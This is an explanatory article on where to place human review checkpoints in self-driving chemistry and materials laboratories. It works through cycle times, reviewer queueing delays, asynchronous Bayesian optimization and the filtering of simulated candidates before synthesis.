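# Where to put human checkpoints in AI research loops that run at different speeds

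## The loops, their boundaries and the kinds of checkpoint

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots or instruments carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Many of these laboratories, mostly in chemistry, materials science and biology, also use computer simulations to decide what is worth making. Simulations run far faster than furnaces or cell cultures, and a human scientist works at a speed somewhere in between. A person who wants to keep some control over the research therefore has to choose at which points to review it.

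*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) gives timings for a robotic laboratory that heats mixed powders to make new solid materials, working with lithium compounds that moisture would spoil. Each sample takes about 19 minutes to dispense and 20 to mix. It then goes into a furnace for a heating cycle that averages 21 hours, and afterwards takes about 37 minutes to grind and prepare for X-ray analysis. The laboratory has two furnaces, each holding up to six samples if they all need the same heating profile, so it can produce at most 12 samples a day.

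Simulation is much faster. *AmorphGen* (2026), a software package for modelling glass-like materials, generated and relaxed 100 structures on one graphics processor in between 48 minutes and 3 hours, depending on the oxide. (Relaxing a structure means shifting its atoms until the calculated forces on them nearly vanish.) The two projects study different materials, so the comparison is rough, but at those rates one processor could produce roughly 700 to 2,600 structures during a single furnace run. A scientist who spent one minute on each of the 2,600 would need 43 hours. She could inspect all twelve physical samples carefully, but only after the powder and furnace time had been used.

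### Two loops and their speeds

Chemists describe their work as a cycle in which they design experiments, make samples, test them and analyse the measurements, then use the analysis to design the next experiments (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*). Automation has gone furthest in making and testing. The step from analysis back to design is harder to automate because it requires interpreting a result in the light of earlier ones and deciding what to do next. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses that step to distinguish a self-driving laboratory from plain automation. A laboratory is self-driving only if the loop also includes choosing and interpreting experiments, so a robot working through a fixed list does not qualify.

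Two loops matter when placing checkpoints. In the simulation loop, software proposes candidates and scores them by computation alone. In the experiment loop, the laboratory makes and measures the chosen candidates, then uses the results to choose more. A campaign is a series of experiments with one stated goal. It usually proceeds in rounds, each a batch of experiments whose results shape the next batch.

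The most widely used method for choosing the next experiment is Bayesian optimization, according to Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, because it finds good conditions with relatively few experiments. It starts by fitting a statistical model, the surrogate, to the results so far. For every untried condition *x* the surrogate gives a predicted value μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). A second formula, the acquisition function, turns the two into a score, and the condition with the highest score goes to the bench. One simple version is

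score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*),

where κ sets how much the method values uncertainty. Suppose condition A has a predicted yield of 70% give or take 2, and condition B has 60% give or take 15. With κ = 1 the scores are 72 and 75, so B runs next, although its predicted yield is lower. With κ = 0.5 they are 71 and 67.5, and A runs. The new measurement then goes into the surrogate, the uncertainty around that condition shrinks, and the calculation starts again.

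Some versions have more terms. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice as expected usefulness plus expected information, minus penalties for cost and risk, and somebody has to set the weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, consider the method well suited to trials that stand alone, but less so to long protocols with curing or annealing steps, whose effects can arrive late and be irreversible. The method also creates a more practical problem for human reviewers, because condition B looks like a mistake to anyone who sees only the predicted yields.

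*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives timescales of milliseconds for device control, seconds for experimental operations, and minutes to hours for scientific decisions. Making the sample often takes longer than any of these. A furnace programme in *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) heats to 1,100 °C over about five hours and holds that temperature for twelve before cooling. Metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, need tens of hours of heating and then several hours each of resting and drying. The robotic platform for making them in *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (2026) should return a result in about a day when it works optimally. Cell cultures incubate on a similar scale. In catalyst research, the slow part is usually the testing, because researchers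 have to watch the material degrade in the reactor over long periods, as the Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) points out.

Some experiment loops are quick. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports a full cycle of about 17 minutes, including nine for synthesis and two for Bayesian optimization. A reviewer who needs an hour to answer would hold up three or four such cycles. Nobody can approve a motor command every few milliseconds, so protection at that level has to be a rule built into the device.

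### Five boundaries

A boundary is a point where work passes from one loop or stage to another. It becomes a checkpoint when a person reviews the work there and can change or stop it. Five boundaries recur in laboratories of this type, in a fixed order.

The first is setting the goal and the limits. *Physical AI* describes current self-driving laboratories as working in a predefined world, where people specify the objectives, workflow, instruments and basic way of interpreting measurements before the campaign begins, and the system then optimizes within those choices. An error here is easy to correct but does serious damage if missed. If the target is the wrong quantity, the system will optimize it efficiently until the budget runs out.

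The next step is choosing which simulated candidates to make. Everything before this step is reversible, since a bad structure on a disk wastes only a few minutes of computing and anyone can delete it. After it, each candidate uses up material and equipment time. The step also cuts the list from thousands of candidates to perhaps a dozen, few enough for a person to realistically read.

The third boundary is the command to the equipment. Even when a candidate is sound, the instructions sent to the bench can be wrong, such as by specifying the wrong volume or a temperature the vessel cannot withstand. *Physical AI* distinguishes between a plan, a request, a confirmation and a fact, which are easy to confuse here. Issuing the task "close the valve" does not mean the valve has closed, and even when the actuator reports completion, a sensor may have to confirm it.

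The laboratory then uses the result to choose the next experiment. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that one false observation can distort later decisions. In Bayesian optimization, for example, if a pipette misses a well and the instrument records zero yield, the surrogate model also lowers its predictions for similar conditions, and the search moves away from a region that nobody has really tested. A check on the raw measurement before it enters the model would catch this, but a check on the next proposed experiment probably would not, because the proposal follows correctly from the bad number.

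The last boundary is between results and a claim, such as that a material is new or that one catalyst beats another. A laboratory that makes more samples per week has more chances to misidentify them. *The Calibration Turn* argues that automated synthesis increases the need for experimental audit, correct identification of the crystal phases in a sample, novelty checks and independent replication.

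### Designs for review

After choosing where to put a checkpoint, a team still has to decide what the person does there and how often. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, finds three common patterns: approval before an action, inspection after it, and a halt when a risk signal appears. Laboratories need finer categories, because one approval can cover a single sample or a month of samples.

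The most direct design is to have a person approve or reject every candidate, command or result. This gives the reviewer the most chances to step in, but it may also wear the reviewer down. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests from AI assistants, one interviewee was quite concerned at first but relaxed as similar requests kept coming. This is a single remark from another field, but the worry is widespread. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the right number of prompts as an open research question, because people approve mechanically when there are too many, and when there are too few, a prompt comes after an irreversible step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action as chains of action lengthen, and recommends human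 decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

At the other extreme, a person approves the campaign limits (the goal, methods, materials and budget) once, and the system acts alone within them. In Liu and colleagues' system, the AI agent drafts the limits from an expert's requirements. These limits cover the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and which plate wells the agent may use. The expert approves them and separately switches the agent on. The value of this approval depends largely on how well the expert can foresee what could happen within the limits.

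It is usually combined with automatic checks, which are fixed software or hardware rules that refuse a request without asking anyone, for instance because the instrument method is not on the approved list. These checks work at any hour and at any speed, but they cover only what someone thought to include. Liu and colleagues state that their checks govern which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

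In escalation, the system halts and hands a person a decision that the rules do not settle. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes automatic escalation when operations approach the edge of a permitted domain or meet a novel situation. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists more specific moments when human attention is most valuable, including before an irreversible contact, in a state outside the system's training, and when two signals disagree about the outcome. Escalation depends on the system recognising these moments, and an agent that confidently misreads a spectrum has no reason to escalate. An agent pause can look like escalation because work stops while the result is judged, but it is not a human checkpoint because the AI system does the judging.

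Review between rounds takes place where the loop already stops. When results arrive in batches, a person can read the whole batch before the next one starts. *Driving school for self-driving labs*, a guide for their operators, describes this sort of role, in which the experimenter monitors progress and adjusts the settings to keep the laboratory heading towards its goal.

Last, a person can review a step after it happens. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that this is not enough for irreversible actions if they leave an unacceptable risk. Whether a review comes in time depends on the step. For example, a review after the final experiment is too late to save the samples but early enough to correct the paper.

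Most of these reviews can be blocking, where the loop waits for the person's decision, or non-blocking, where other work continues. For AI agents in general, *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends combining the two by suspending only the branches that depend on the held action, letting the rest continue, and checking the suspended steps against current data before releasing them. In a laboratory, unrelated samples would stay in the furnace while a chemist examines a doubtful X-ray pattern, and only the follow-up experiments that rely on that pattern would wait.

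### Four conditions for a review to constrain an outcome

A signature on an approval does not show that the approval had any effect. Researchers have tried to identify what is missing when human oversight is ineffective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require that the overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether the right information is available, whether people can detect and interpret it, whether they can act, and whether the intervention is feasible at that moment. Both lists start from the person, but in a laboratory with loops at different speeds, how the work is arranged matters as much, because a capable and willing reviewer can still arrive too late or be bypassed.

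Four conditions are useful for placing checkpoints: the review comes before the step that nobody can undo, the reviewer sees enough to tell good work from bad, she can refuse approval, and the work cannot bypass the review.

The simplest way for a checkpoint to fail is to come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as "notification rather than control" if an agent has already taken an irreversible action before it asks. Liu and colleagues had a mild case of this while their agent was measuring a plate of 28 small reactions to find which oxidant made the most of a certain dye. Eleven injections into the instrument had run before the researcher approved the campaign limits. Little was at stake because an injection only measures a sample that already exists, but the approval could not affect those eleven.

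On the same plate, a reviewer who acted in time could still have chosen badly. Conversion, a common measure of a reaction, is the share of the starting material used up. The hypochlorite conditions used up nearly all of it but gave less than a tenth of the product signal of the best potassium permanganate well. A reviewer who saw only conversion would have approved the wrong conditions, which the team avoided by also measuring the product. A working gate is also little evidence of good judgement behind it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a gate for robot actions blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but acknowledges that the experiment drew the approvals at random. Time to think is also part of this condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists it with usable evidence, authority and a means of changing the outcome, and considers approval largely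 formal without them.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for powers of refusal that only seem to give the overseer influence. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a setting that disregards the human's actions by default. Gaube and colleagues add that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. If a chemist may reject a furnace load but has to justify an idle robot each time she does, her power to refuse is weaker than the procedure suggests.

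In Liu and colleagues' campaign, a limit changed after a person had approved it. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The researcher had asked for the change, so it overrode nobody, but Liu and colleagues still count it as a limitation of the design that formally approved limits could later change without a second approval.

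## What waiting for a person costs

A blocking review lengthens the cycle by as long as it lasts. If a cycle takes *T* hours without review and the review adds *R* hours, then

slowdown = (*T* + *R*) / *T*.

A slowdown of 2 means half as many cycles in a month. The slowdown depends only on the ratio of *R* to *T*, so the same ten-minute review can barely slow the laboratory at one boundary and slow it severely at another.

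In a hypothetical example, a laboratory runs 600 one-minute simulations one after another, then makes the best candidate in a 20-hour experiment. The simulations take 10 hours, so the full cycle takes 30. If a scientist spends ten minutes reviewing each simulation before the next may start, she adds 100 hours, and the cycle takes about 4.3 times as long. If she spends ten minutes reviewing only the chosen candidate before the experiment, the cycle grows by about 0.6%. She gives up little control over what happens in the laboratory, since the other 599 candidates are never made, but she will not notice if the software rejected a good one.

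Letting the simulations run on while she reads barely helps, because the reading still takes 100 hours. If the experiment has to wait until she finishes, the cycle takes 120 hours, four times the original. The only real remedy is to read less. A team that can accept a 10% slowdown has three hours per cycle for blocking review, enough for 18 ten-minute reviews. It could review the ten best candidates and eight rejected ones picked at random.

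### Nights, weekends and queues

Now suppose the reviewer works only 8 hours in every 24 and requests arrive at random times. Two-thirds of them arrive while she is away and wait 8 hours on average, half the length of her 16-hour absence. The mean wait over all requests is 2/3 × 8, or 5.3 hours, which is about 18% of the 30-hour cycle and 32 times as long as the reading takes. Shortening the review form would save a few minutes at most, whereas finding someone to answer in the evening could save hours.

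The mean wait grows with the square of the time the reviewer is away. If the reviewer is away for *a* hours each day, a request has probability *a*/24 of arriving in that gap and then waits *a*/2 hours on average, so the mean wait across all requests is *a*²/48 hours. A second reviewer who covers another eight hours cuts the gap from 16 hours to 8 and the mean wait from 5.3 hours to about 1.3. Weekends lengthen the wait. Someone who works nine to five from Monday to Friday is away for four gaps of 16 hours and one of 64 each week, and the same reasoning gives a mean wait of 15.2 hours.

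Requests from a single regular loop arrive at predictable times, not at random. If the reviewer approves an experiment at 9 a.m. on Monday, the 30-hour cycle brings the next request at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, while she is at work, and the one after that at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, after she has left. That request waits 12 hours, until Thursday morning, when the pattern starts again. The average wait is six hours per cycle, close to the random estimate, but a team can plan around it. A cycle of about 24 hours, review included, would bring every weekday request at the same time of day, and none would wait overnight. In the assumed laboratory, that means running about 240 simulations instead of 600, which may be worthwhile if the last 360 rarely change the choice.

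Several loops that share one reviewer create another kind of wait, because a request can arrive while she is busy with somebody else's. The simplest queueing formula is

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates in requests per hour. The result covers waiting and reading together. The formula assumes one reviewer who takes requests in order, random arrivals, and reading times that vary a lot around their mean. A scientist who needs ten minutes per review has a capacity of six an hour. With three arrivals an hour, a request takes 20 minutes on average, ten of them reading. With 5.5 arrivals an hour it takes 2 hours. The workload has not quite doubled, but the delay is six times as long. At that point she is busy 92% of the time, which might look like good use of an expensive scientist, while the equipment stands idle behind her.

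At six or more arrivals an hour, the queue has no stable length. The 600 simulations finish at 60 an hour, ten times her capacity, so she could never keep up with them. A few blocking loops cannot build an endless queue, because a loop that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests, but their machines sit idle while they wait. The formula also assumes that she spends ten minutes on each request however long the queue grows. If she approved requests without checking them, the queue would shrink, but the requests would no longer be reviewed.

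### Early measurements

Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues made an early attempt to quantify such delays in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?* (2023). Their loop ran entirely on computers and calculated how strongly a hydroxyl group (one oxygen and one hydrogen atom) binds to a copper surface containing a single nickel atom. Researchers use this binding strength to predict how well the surface would work as a catalyst. For the traditional route, they timed a researcher doing the preparation and bookkeeping by hand. The six manual steps took 49 minutes in total, including 16 to build the clean surface and 10 to find the sites where the group could attach. Software did the same steps in about 15 seconds.

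The larger loss came after the researcher had submitted the job. These calculations run for most of a day or longer and end at unpredictable hours, and someone may then have to correct an error or resubmit the job. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues simulated the wait for that person, or "human lag", instead of observing it, and they list their assumptions in the supplement to the paper's 2022 preprint. On weekdays, a job that ends between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. waits one hour on average, one that ends between 5 and 11 p.m. waits three, and one that ends overnight waits five. At weekends the researcher checks once, and the average wait is 24 hours. They drew a million job endings at random times through the week and got a lag of about nine hours per job.

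Under the same assumptions, the mean wait is 3.2 hours on weekdays and 9.1 hours over the whole week, with weekends accounting for three-quarters of the total waiting time. The 9.1-hour figure therefore depends heavily on one guess about how often a researcher checks her jobs on a Saturday. If she checked twice each weekend, halving the weekend wait, the mean would fall below six hours.

Kavalsky and colleagues estimate that their automated loop evaluates candidates about ten times faster than the traditional route, or 15 to 20 times faster when machine-learning models replace some of the slow calculations. Only part of the tenfold speedup comes from removing the wait for people. One binding calculation took 72 hours by the traditional route, including that wait, and 20 hours when automated. Half of the 52 hours saved came from better starting structures and settings, which cut computing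 time from 46 hours to 20. The other 26 hours were waiting time, which would fit about three delays of nine hours each. The remaining factor of three in the tenfold speedup comes from choosing candidates with a statistical model instead of at random.

The same 26-hour wait causes a proportionally larger delay as the machines get faster. It makes a 46-hour calculation take about 1.6 times as long, and would make the 20-hour version take 2.3 times as long. This is a problem for any laboratory that speeds up its equipment without changing its approval procedure.

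The researcher in this model restarts jobs but does not judge them, so the study does not measure review directly. But a job that needs the same person's approval would wait through the same nights and weekends. Kavalsky and colleagues also distinguish project time, which runs until the work is finished, from researcher time, which is the time the scientist spends on it. An approval can take ten minutes of researcher time and five hours of project time, and a scientist who notices only her own ten minutes will think the checkpoint barely delays the project.

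Few groups seem to have timed the waiting since then, though the operator's time was recorded in one agent-led mass-spectrometry run. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) log waiting for the operator separately. Their AI agent writes programs for a robot arm that pours, heats and measures, and it asks a person to do whatever the arm cannot, such as refilling a cup or moving a cable. Each wait is measured from the request to its answer. In a task that splits water between two dishes, the agent made three requests in each of the first two runs and none in the fifth, as it built up a store of programs and notes from earlier runs. A longer task, in which it made a conductive gel and measured it, took 3 hours 39 minutes excluding the waits. About two hours of that went on heating and stirring, and most of the rest on the agent's reasoning and programming and the arm's movements.

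Xu and colleagues exclude waiting from the run times they compare, which is fair for measuring how quickly the agent learns. A laboratory planning its staffing would have to include both the waiting and the time the researchers spent between runs reviewing and correcting the agent's notes. The study had one bench and one operator and ran each condition once, so it is more useful as an example of how to record waiting than as an estimate of a typical wait. It also concerns requests for help, which are easier to reduce than requests for judgement. An agent can learn to pour without help, but if a rule requires a person to approve every new material, the agent will still have to ask however much it practises.

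### Reading while the experiment runs

A slow experiment also gives people time to read. In a non-blocking review, the scientist examines the next candidate while the current one is still in the furnace. Sutter, Comas-Leon and colleagues (2026), in *Work While They Sleep*, worked out the same idea for the software that chooses experiments. Normally that software sits idle during an experiment, and then the equipment sits idle while the software calculates what to do next. Their method does the long part of the calculation early. While the experiment runs, it draws many plausible versions of the statistical model from the results so far. When the new result arrives, it gives more weight to the versions that predicted it well, which takes very little time. The pause before the next experiment is then

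pause = max(0, preparation time − experiment time) + finishing time.

Preparation done during an experiment lengthens the pause afterward only if it takes longer than the experiment. Sutter and colleagues tested this by looking up recorded measurements of solar-cell materials as if each were a new experiment. With a demanding type of model, the pause grew to as much as 24 minutes under the ordinary method as results accumulated, but stayed under three seconds with their method.

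They were concerned with computing time, but the formula works just as well for reading. If the assumed laboratory runs the 600 simulations for the next candidate during the current 20-hour experiment, the cycle falls from 30 hours to 20, before counting any delay from review. The simulations finish after ten hours, which leaves the scientist ten hours to respond, and she needs only ten minutes to read the results. A request that arrives just after she leaves at 5 p.m. waits 16 hours and delays the next experiment by about six, but most requests cause no delay. If requests arrive at random and she works every day, the average delay falls from 5.3 hours to about 45 minutes. Weekends still cause long delays, because a 20-hour experiment can't cover a 64-hour gap.

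Fast experiments leave much less time for review while they run. One of the recorded datasets that Sutter and colleagues used comes from a robot that tuned a chemical-analysis instrument, at about four minutes per experiment. If each experiment needed a ten-minute review, the loop could go no faster than the reviewer. Even if she worked without pause, the loop would take 2.5 times as long, compared with 3.5 times under blocking review, where the robot waits for each decision. At that speed, it makes more sense to approve limits for the whole campaign than to approve each experiment.

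The drawback of non-blocking review is that someone chooses the next candidate before seeing the current result. If that result is a surprise, the approval may be based on assumptions that are already wrong. Sutter and colleagues have a simple warning for the equivalent problem in their software. When only a few of the prepared models predicted the new result, nearly all the weight falls on those few, and the program can flag its next choice as less reliable. A laboratory could similarly make a human approval lapse if the pending result falls outside an expected range. The scientist would then have to look again only after surprises, when her judgement is probably most useful.

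### How much older information costs

Optimization researchers have studied the effect of choosing experiments before earlier results arrive, mainly to keep several machines busy. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) lists delayed measurements and parallel experiments among the ways real campaigns differ from the textbook method. Batch optimization chooses experiments in rounds, while asynchronous optimization chooses a new one whenever a machine becomes free, even if other results are pending. If a person reviews the next experiment while the current one runs, a laboratory with one furnace chooses each experiment with exactly one result pending, just as a laboratory with two furnaces and no review does.

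*Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical analysis of a method that draws one plausible version of the response surface at random from a statistical model and tests the best point on it. The analysis shows that running *n* experiments across several machines is essentially equivalent to running them in sequence. Under a time limit, the asynchronous version does better than both the sequential version and the one that waits for whole batches, because it completes more experiments.

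Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization*, reached a similar result for the score in the earlier yield example, μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*). With *q* experiments under way at any time, they bound the expected shortfall after *n* results, meaning the gap between the best possible outcome and the best one tested so far. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

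√( ξ_q · Ψ_n · log *n* / *n* ).

Ψ_n is the most that *n* experiments could reveal about the response surface, and ξ_q represents the information missing from the *q* − 1 pending results. ξ_q has a ceiling that does not depend on *n*, so pending results increase the bound by a limited factor but do not change how quickly it shrinks as the campaign goes on. This is reassuring for long campaigns, but less so for a campaign of 30 experiments, where a constant factor could matter a good deal. The bound is only an upper limit, so the real loss may be much smaller.

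Riegler and colleagues found that software rarely proposes near-copies of experiments already under way, even when it chooses without their results. Researchers had worried about this repetition, but each result that does arrive changes the model enough to move the next choice elsewhere. In their tests, which ran up to 20 evaluations at once on a simulator of planetary evolution, the ordinary scoring rules matched or beat methods designed to keep experiments different from one another. New results changed the model's general assumptions most at the start of a campaign and hardly at all near the end. A missing result therefore probably does the most harm in the first few experiments, which is a reason to make the loop wait for early reviews and let later ones run alongside the work.

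Choosing experiments in batches rather than one at a time mostly gives similar results, with some loss per experiment. *Batch Bayesian optimization of attosecond betatron pulses from laser wakefield acceleration* (2026) compared batches of one, four and eight simulations of an X-ray source and found similar results for a similar number of simulations. In a simulated protein search with batches of up to 16, *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports needing fewer rounds but slightly more evaluations to reach a target. The loss is clearer in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025), where choosing one point at a time made the fastest progress per evaluation and larger batches were slower, though still competitive at the end. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes and tests hypotheses on existing datasets, took about eight hours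 to run 500 analyses in batches of five, about the same time as 100 in sequence, with no loss in the number of distinct surprising findings.

All of these tests ran on computers, and none of them yields a percentage that a chemist could simply copy. They do suggest what to compare. Suppose that older information forces a laboratory to run a fraction *p* more experiments to reach the same goal. If the review then fits entirely inside the experiment, non-blocking review finishes sooner whenever

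*p* < *R* / *T*.

Waiting for a reviewer who is always available lengthens the original 30-hour cycle by 0.6%, so waiting is better if going ahead without her would lose almost any information. The cycle grows by about 18% if she works eight hours a day, and by about 51% if she also takes weekends off. The "slightly more evaluations" needed without waiting are unlikely to mean 50% more, so going ahead is probably faster in that last case. But this compares only time. Extra experiments also use up material, and a laboratory with a scarce sample or a toxic reagent may reasonably prefer to wait.

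### Experiments saved and hours saved

Published figures for how much self-driving laboratories speed up research usually leave these waits out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed such figures and found a median acceleration factor of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. They define the factor as

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the algorithm needs,

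where both have to reach the same performance. A factor of 6 means that the algorithm needs ten experiments where the reference needs 60. Neither number contains any hours, so the factor would be the same if every experiment waited a week for approval.

The baseline is usually random sampling, which few chemists would choose. Adesiji and colleagues found few comparisons with people, and the gains there were smaller. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of about 1.3. In another comparison, 50 expert chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. Most of the benchmarks were also retrospective. The algorithm "ran" each experiment by looking up its result in a table of finished ones, so these benchmarks involved no waiting.

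The speedup in time is the acceleration factor, which compares numbers of experiments, multiplied by the reference cycle time and divided by the self-driving laboratory's cycle time, including review. Assume a factor of 6 and a 30-hour cycle for both campaigns before review, with no waiting in the reference campaign. A daily reviewer who is away for 16 hours a day then reduces the speedup to about 5.1. Ten minutes of blocking review for each of the 600 simulations reduces it to 1.4, which removes nearly all the benefit of choosing experiments well. Manual campaigns also involve waiting, and counting it would make the self-driving laboratory's speedup larger.

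The usual practice of stopping after a fixed number of experiments assumes that every experiment uses the same resources and that the decisions between them use none. Bravo-Abad's software, described in *CADAQUES* (2026), counts both experiments and decisions against one budget, with separate entries for elapsed time, processor hours, money and language-model tokens (the small units of text that providers bill for). The entries are separate because there is no fixed rate for converting, say, an hour at an instrument into an hour of computing. An AI agent's reasoning should count toward the budget too, including in laboratories like that of Liu and colleagues. Elapsed time includes the time the planner takes to decide, so it would also include any wait while the planner consulted a person. The budget has no entry for the reviewer's own hours, so a laboratory would have to add one.

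## Choosing which simulated candidates are made

A simulation loop discards almost everything it generates before anyone tries to make it in a laboratory. The best-known case is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new inorganic crystals. Software proposes structures, a neural network estimates their energies, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones and provides data for retraining the network. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that they rated as the most stable. Before that, researchers knew of about 48,000 computationally stable materials, according to the main GNoME paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the new crystals, equal to 0.2% of the 380,000. Those laboratories were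 not working from GNoME's list, and nobody has tried to make most of the rest, so this percentage is not a success rate.

"Stable" has a narrow meaning here. Chemists compare a candidate with every known compound, or mixture of compounds, that has the same overall composition:

energy above the hull = candidate's energy − lowest energy available at that composition,

measured per atom, with the candidate itself included in the comparison. A value of zero means that nothing known beats it. The calculation normally describes a crystal at absolute zero and does not cover how anyone would make it. The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri later examined GNoME's candidates and found little evidence that they were at once new, credible and useful, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recounts.

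Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, started with crystals from GNoME and two other databases and continued through to synthesis in a furnace. Their software gives each candidate a score that estimates whether a laboratory could make it with existing methods.

| Candidates left | What made the cut |
|---|---|
| 4.4 million | Starting pool from three databases |
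| 1.3 million | Synthesizability score |
| about 15,000 | Much stricter score, and no platinum-group metals |
| about 500 | Fixed rules against toxic compounds and anything but oxides |
| 80 | A language model searching the web, then an expert |
| 24 | Software, grouping recipes that could share a furnace |
| 16 | Eight samples stuck to their crucibles |
| 7 | X-ray measurements matched the target |

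A person reading the whole pool at one minute per structure would need about 37 working years. Software and fixed rules removed 99.99% of the pool before the expert reviewed the remaining 500 or so candidates. Any of the 80 was acceptable, so the final 24 were selected to let twelve samples be heated together, rather than by the expert's judgment.

### What the shortlist leaves out

A reviewer given 500 candidates cannot tell whether the discarded millions included something better, which could easily happen. Prein and colleagues point out that one large database lists 21 silica structures within 0.01 electronvolts of the hull, but cristobalite, one of the most common forms of silica, is not among them. A filter with that cutoff would keep those 21 structures and discard cristobalite, a real mineral.

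The candidates that survive can also be wrong in ways that can't be seen from their own entries. An, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, rechecked 894 materials that an earlier automated search had reported as stable. They set aside 142 rare-earth compounds, for which the calculations are unreliable, and two structures with overlapping atoms. They also removed 72 duplicates and 75 materials already in a standard database, 59 of them as experimental structures. Of the remaining 603, only 298 were still stable when compared with a fuller set of competing compounds.

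One of the candidates that lost its place on the hull was a vanadium bromide, VBr₅. It sat exactly on the hull when compared only with compounds in the standard database, but 29 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom above it when the comparison included two other vanadium bromides proposed by the same search. A chemist could study the VBr₅ entry without finding the mistake, because the mistake was in the list of competing compounds. A missing competitor can only make a candidate look more stable than it is.

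Random errors start out running both ways, but picking the highest scores turns them into a bias as well. Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates for some useful property. Their true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulation adds a random error whose standard deviation is also 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. If everything follows a bell curve, the ten highest scores average about 87. What those ten are really worth follows from

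expected true value = average + *r* × (score − average),

where *r* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Here *r* is one half, so the ten winners are really worth about 69. The simulation is right on average across all 1,000 candidates. The winners are simply the ones whose errors were mostly in their favour.

With a million candidates and the same errors, the top ten would score about 113 but be worth about 82. The larger search finds better candidates, but their scores overstate their worth by more.

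A score causes worse trouble when it is less reliable for some candidates than for others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 candidates have unfamiliar chemistry, and the error has a standard deviation of 20 for them and 5 for everything else. Their true values are no better than those of the rest, but about eight of the top ten will come from the unfamiliar 100, with scores around 92 and true values around 58. The other two will have scores around 85 and true values around 78, so a laboratory that follows the ranking will make the worse candidates first.

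The formula above would correct this, because *r* is only 0.2 for the unfamiliar candidates and 0.8 for the others. But using it requires knowing how large the errors are, which is hardest for unfamiliar chemistry. Bayesian optimization deliberately sends uncertain candidates to the bench to learn from them, which is reasonable as long as the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

Prein and colleagues met this problem in preliminary work, when they chose nine candidates with a score based only on chemical composition and made none of them. Most were implausible crystal forms of well-known compounds. The score also overrated materials with intricate arrangements of several metals, such as ScTa₅Nb₆Tc₁₂, which are common in computed databases but rare in laboratories. A score based only on structure removed those but favoured impossible chemistry, such as AsH₄F₇. The final version ranks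 every candidate on both scores and averages the two ranks, so a candidate has to do well on both. Nobody had trained the search to exploit the composition score, but picking the top-scoring candidates was enough to select for its errors. A generator that learns from its own scores could make the problem worse by producing more of whatever the score overrates.

### Whether experts choose better

The usual approach is to have an experienced chemist look over the list. *Predicting the synthesizability of crystalline inorganic materials* (Antoniuk et al., 2023) tested how well that works. Twenty experts each tried to pick out the nine materials that chemists had already made from a list of 100 chemical formulas. A computer had generated the other 91. Random guessing would find 0.8 of the nine on average. The best expert found four, and the experts reported taking around half an hour. A neural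 network called SynthNN found six, which was typical for it, since it averaged 5.84 across 267 such quizzes.

The experts too often picked materials with only two elements, which made up about 31% of their picks but 15% of real inorganic materials. They also did worse on formulas containing transition metals or rare earths. Their pooled answers were considerably more accurate than the average expert's.

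I would not put too much weight on six against four, however one reads it, and the larger problem is the 91 false formulas.

The computer drew their proportions at random from whole numbers up to 20, which probably made many of them less plausible than anything on a real shortlist. The task in the quiz was also to pick out materials somebody had already made, not to predict which new ones a laboratory could make.

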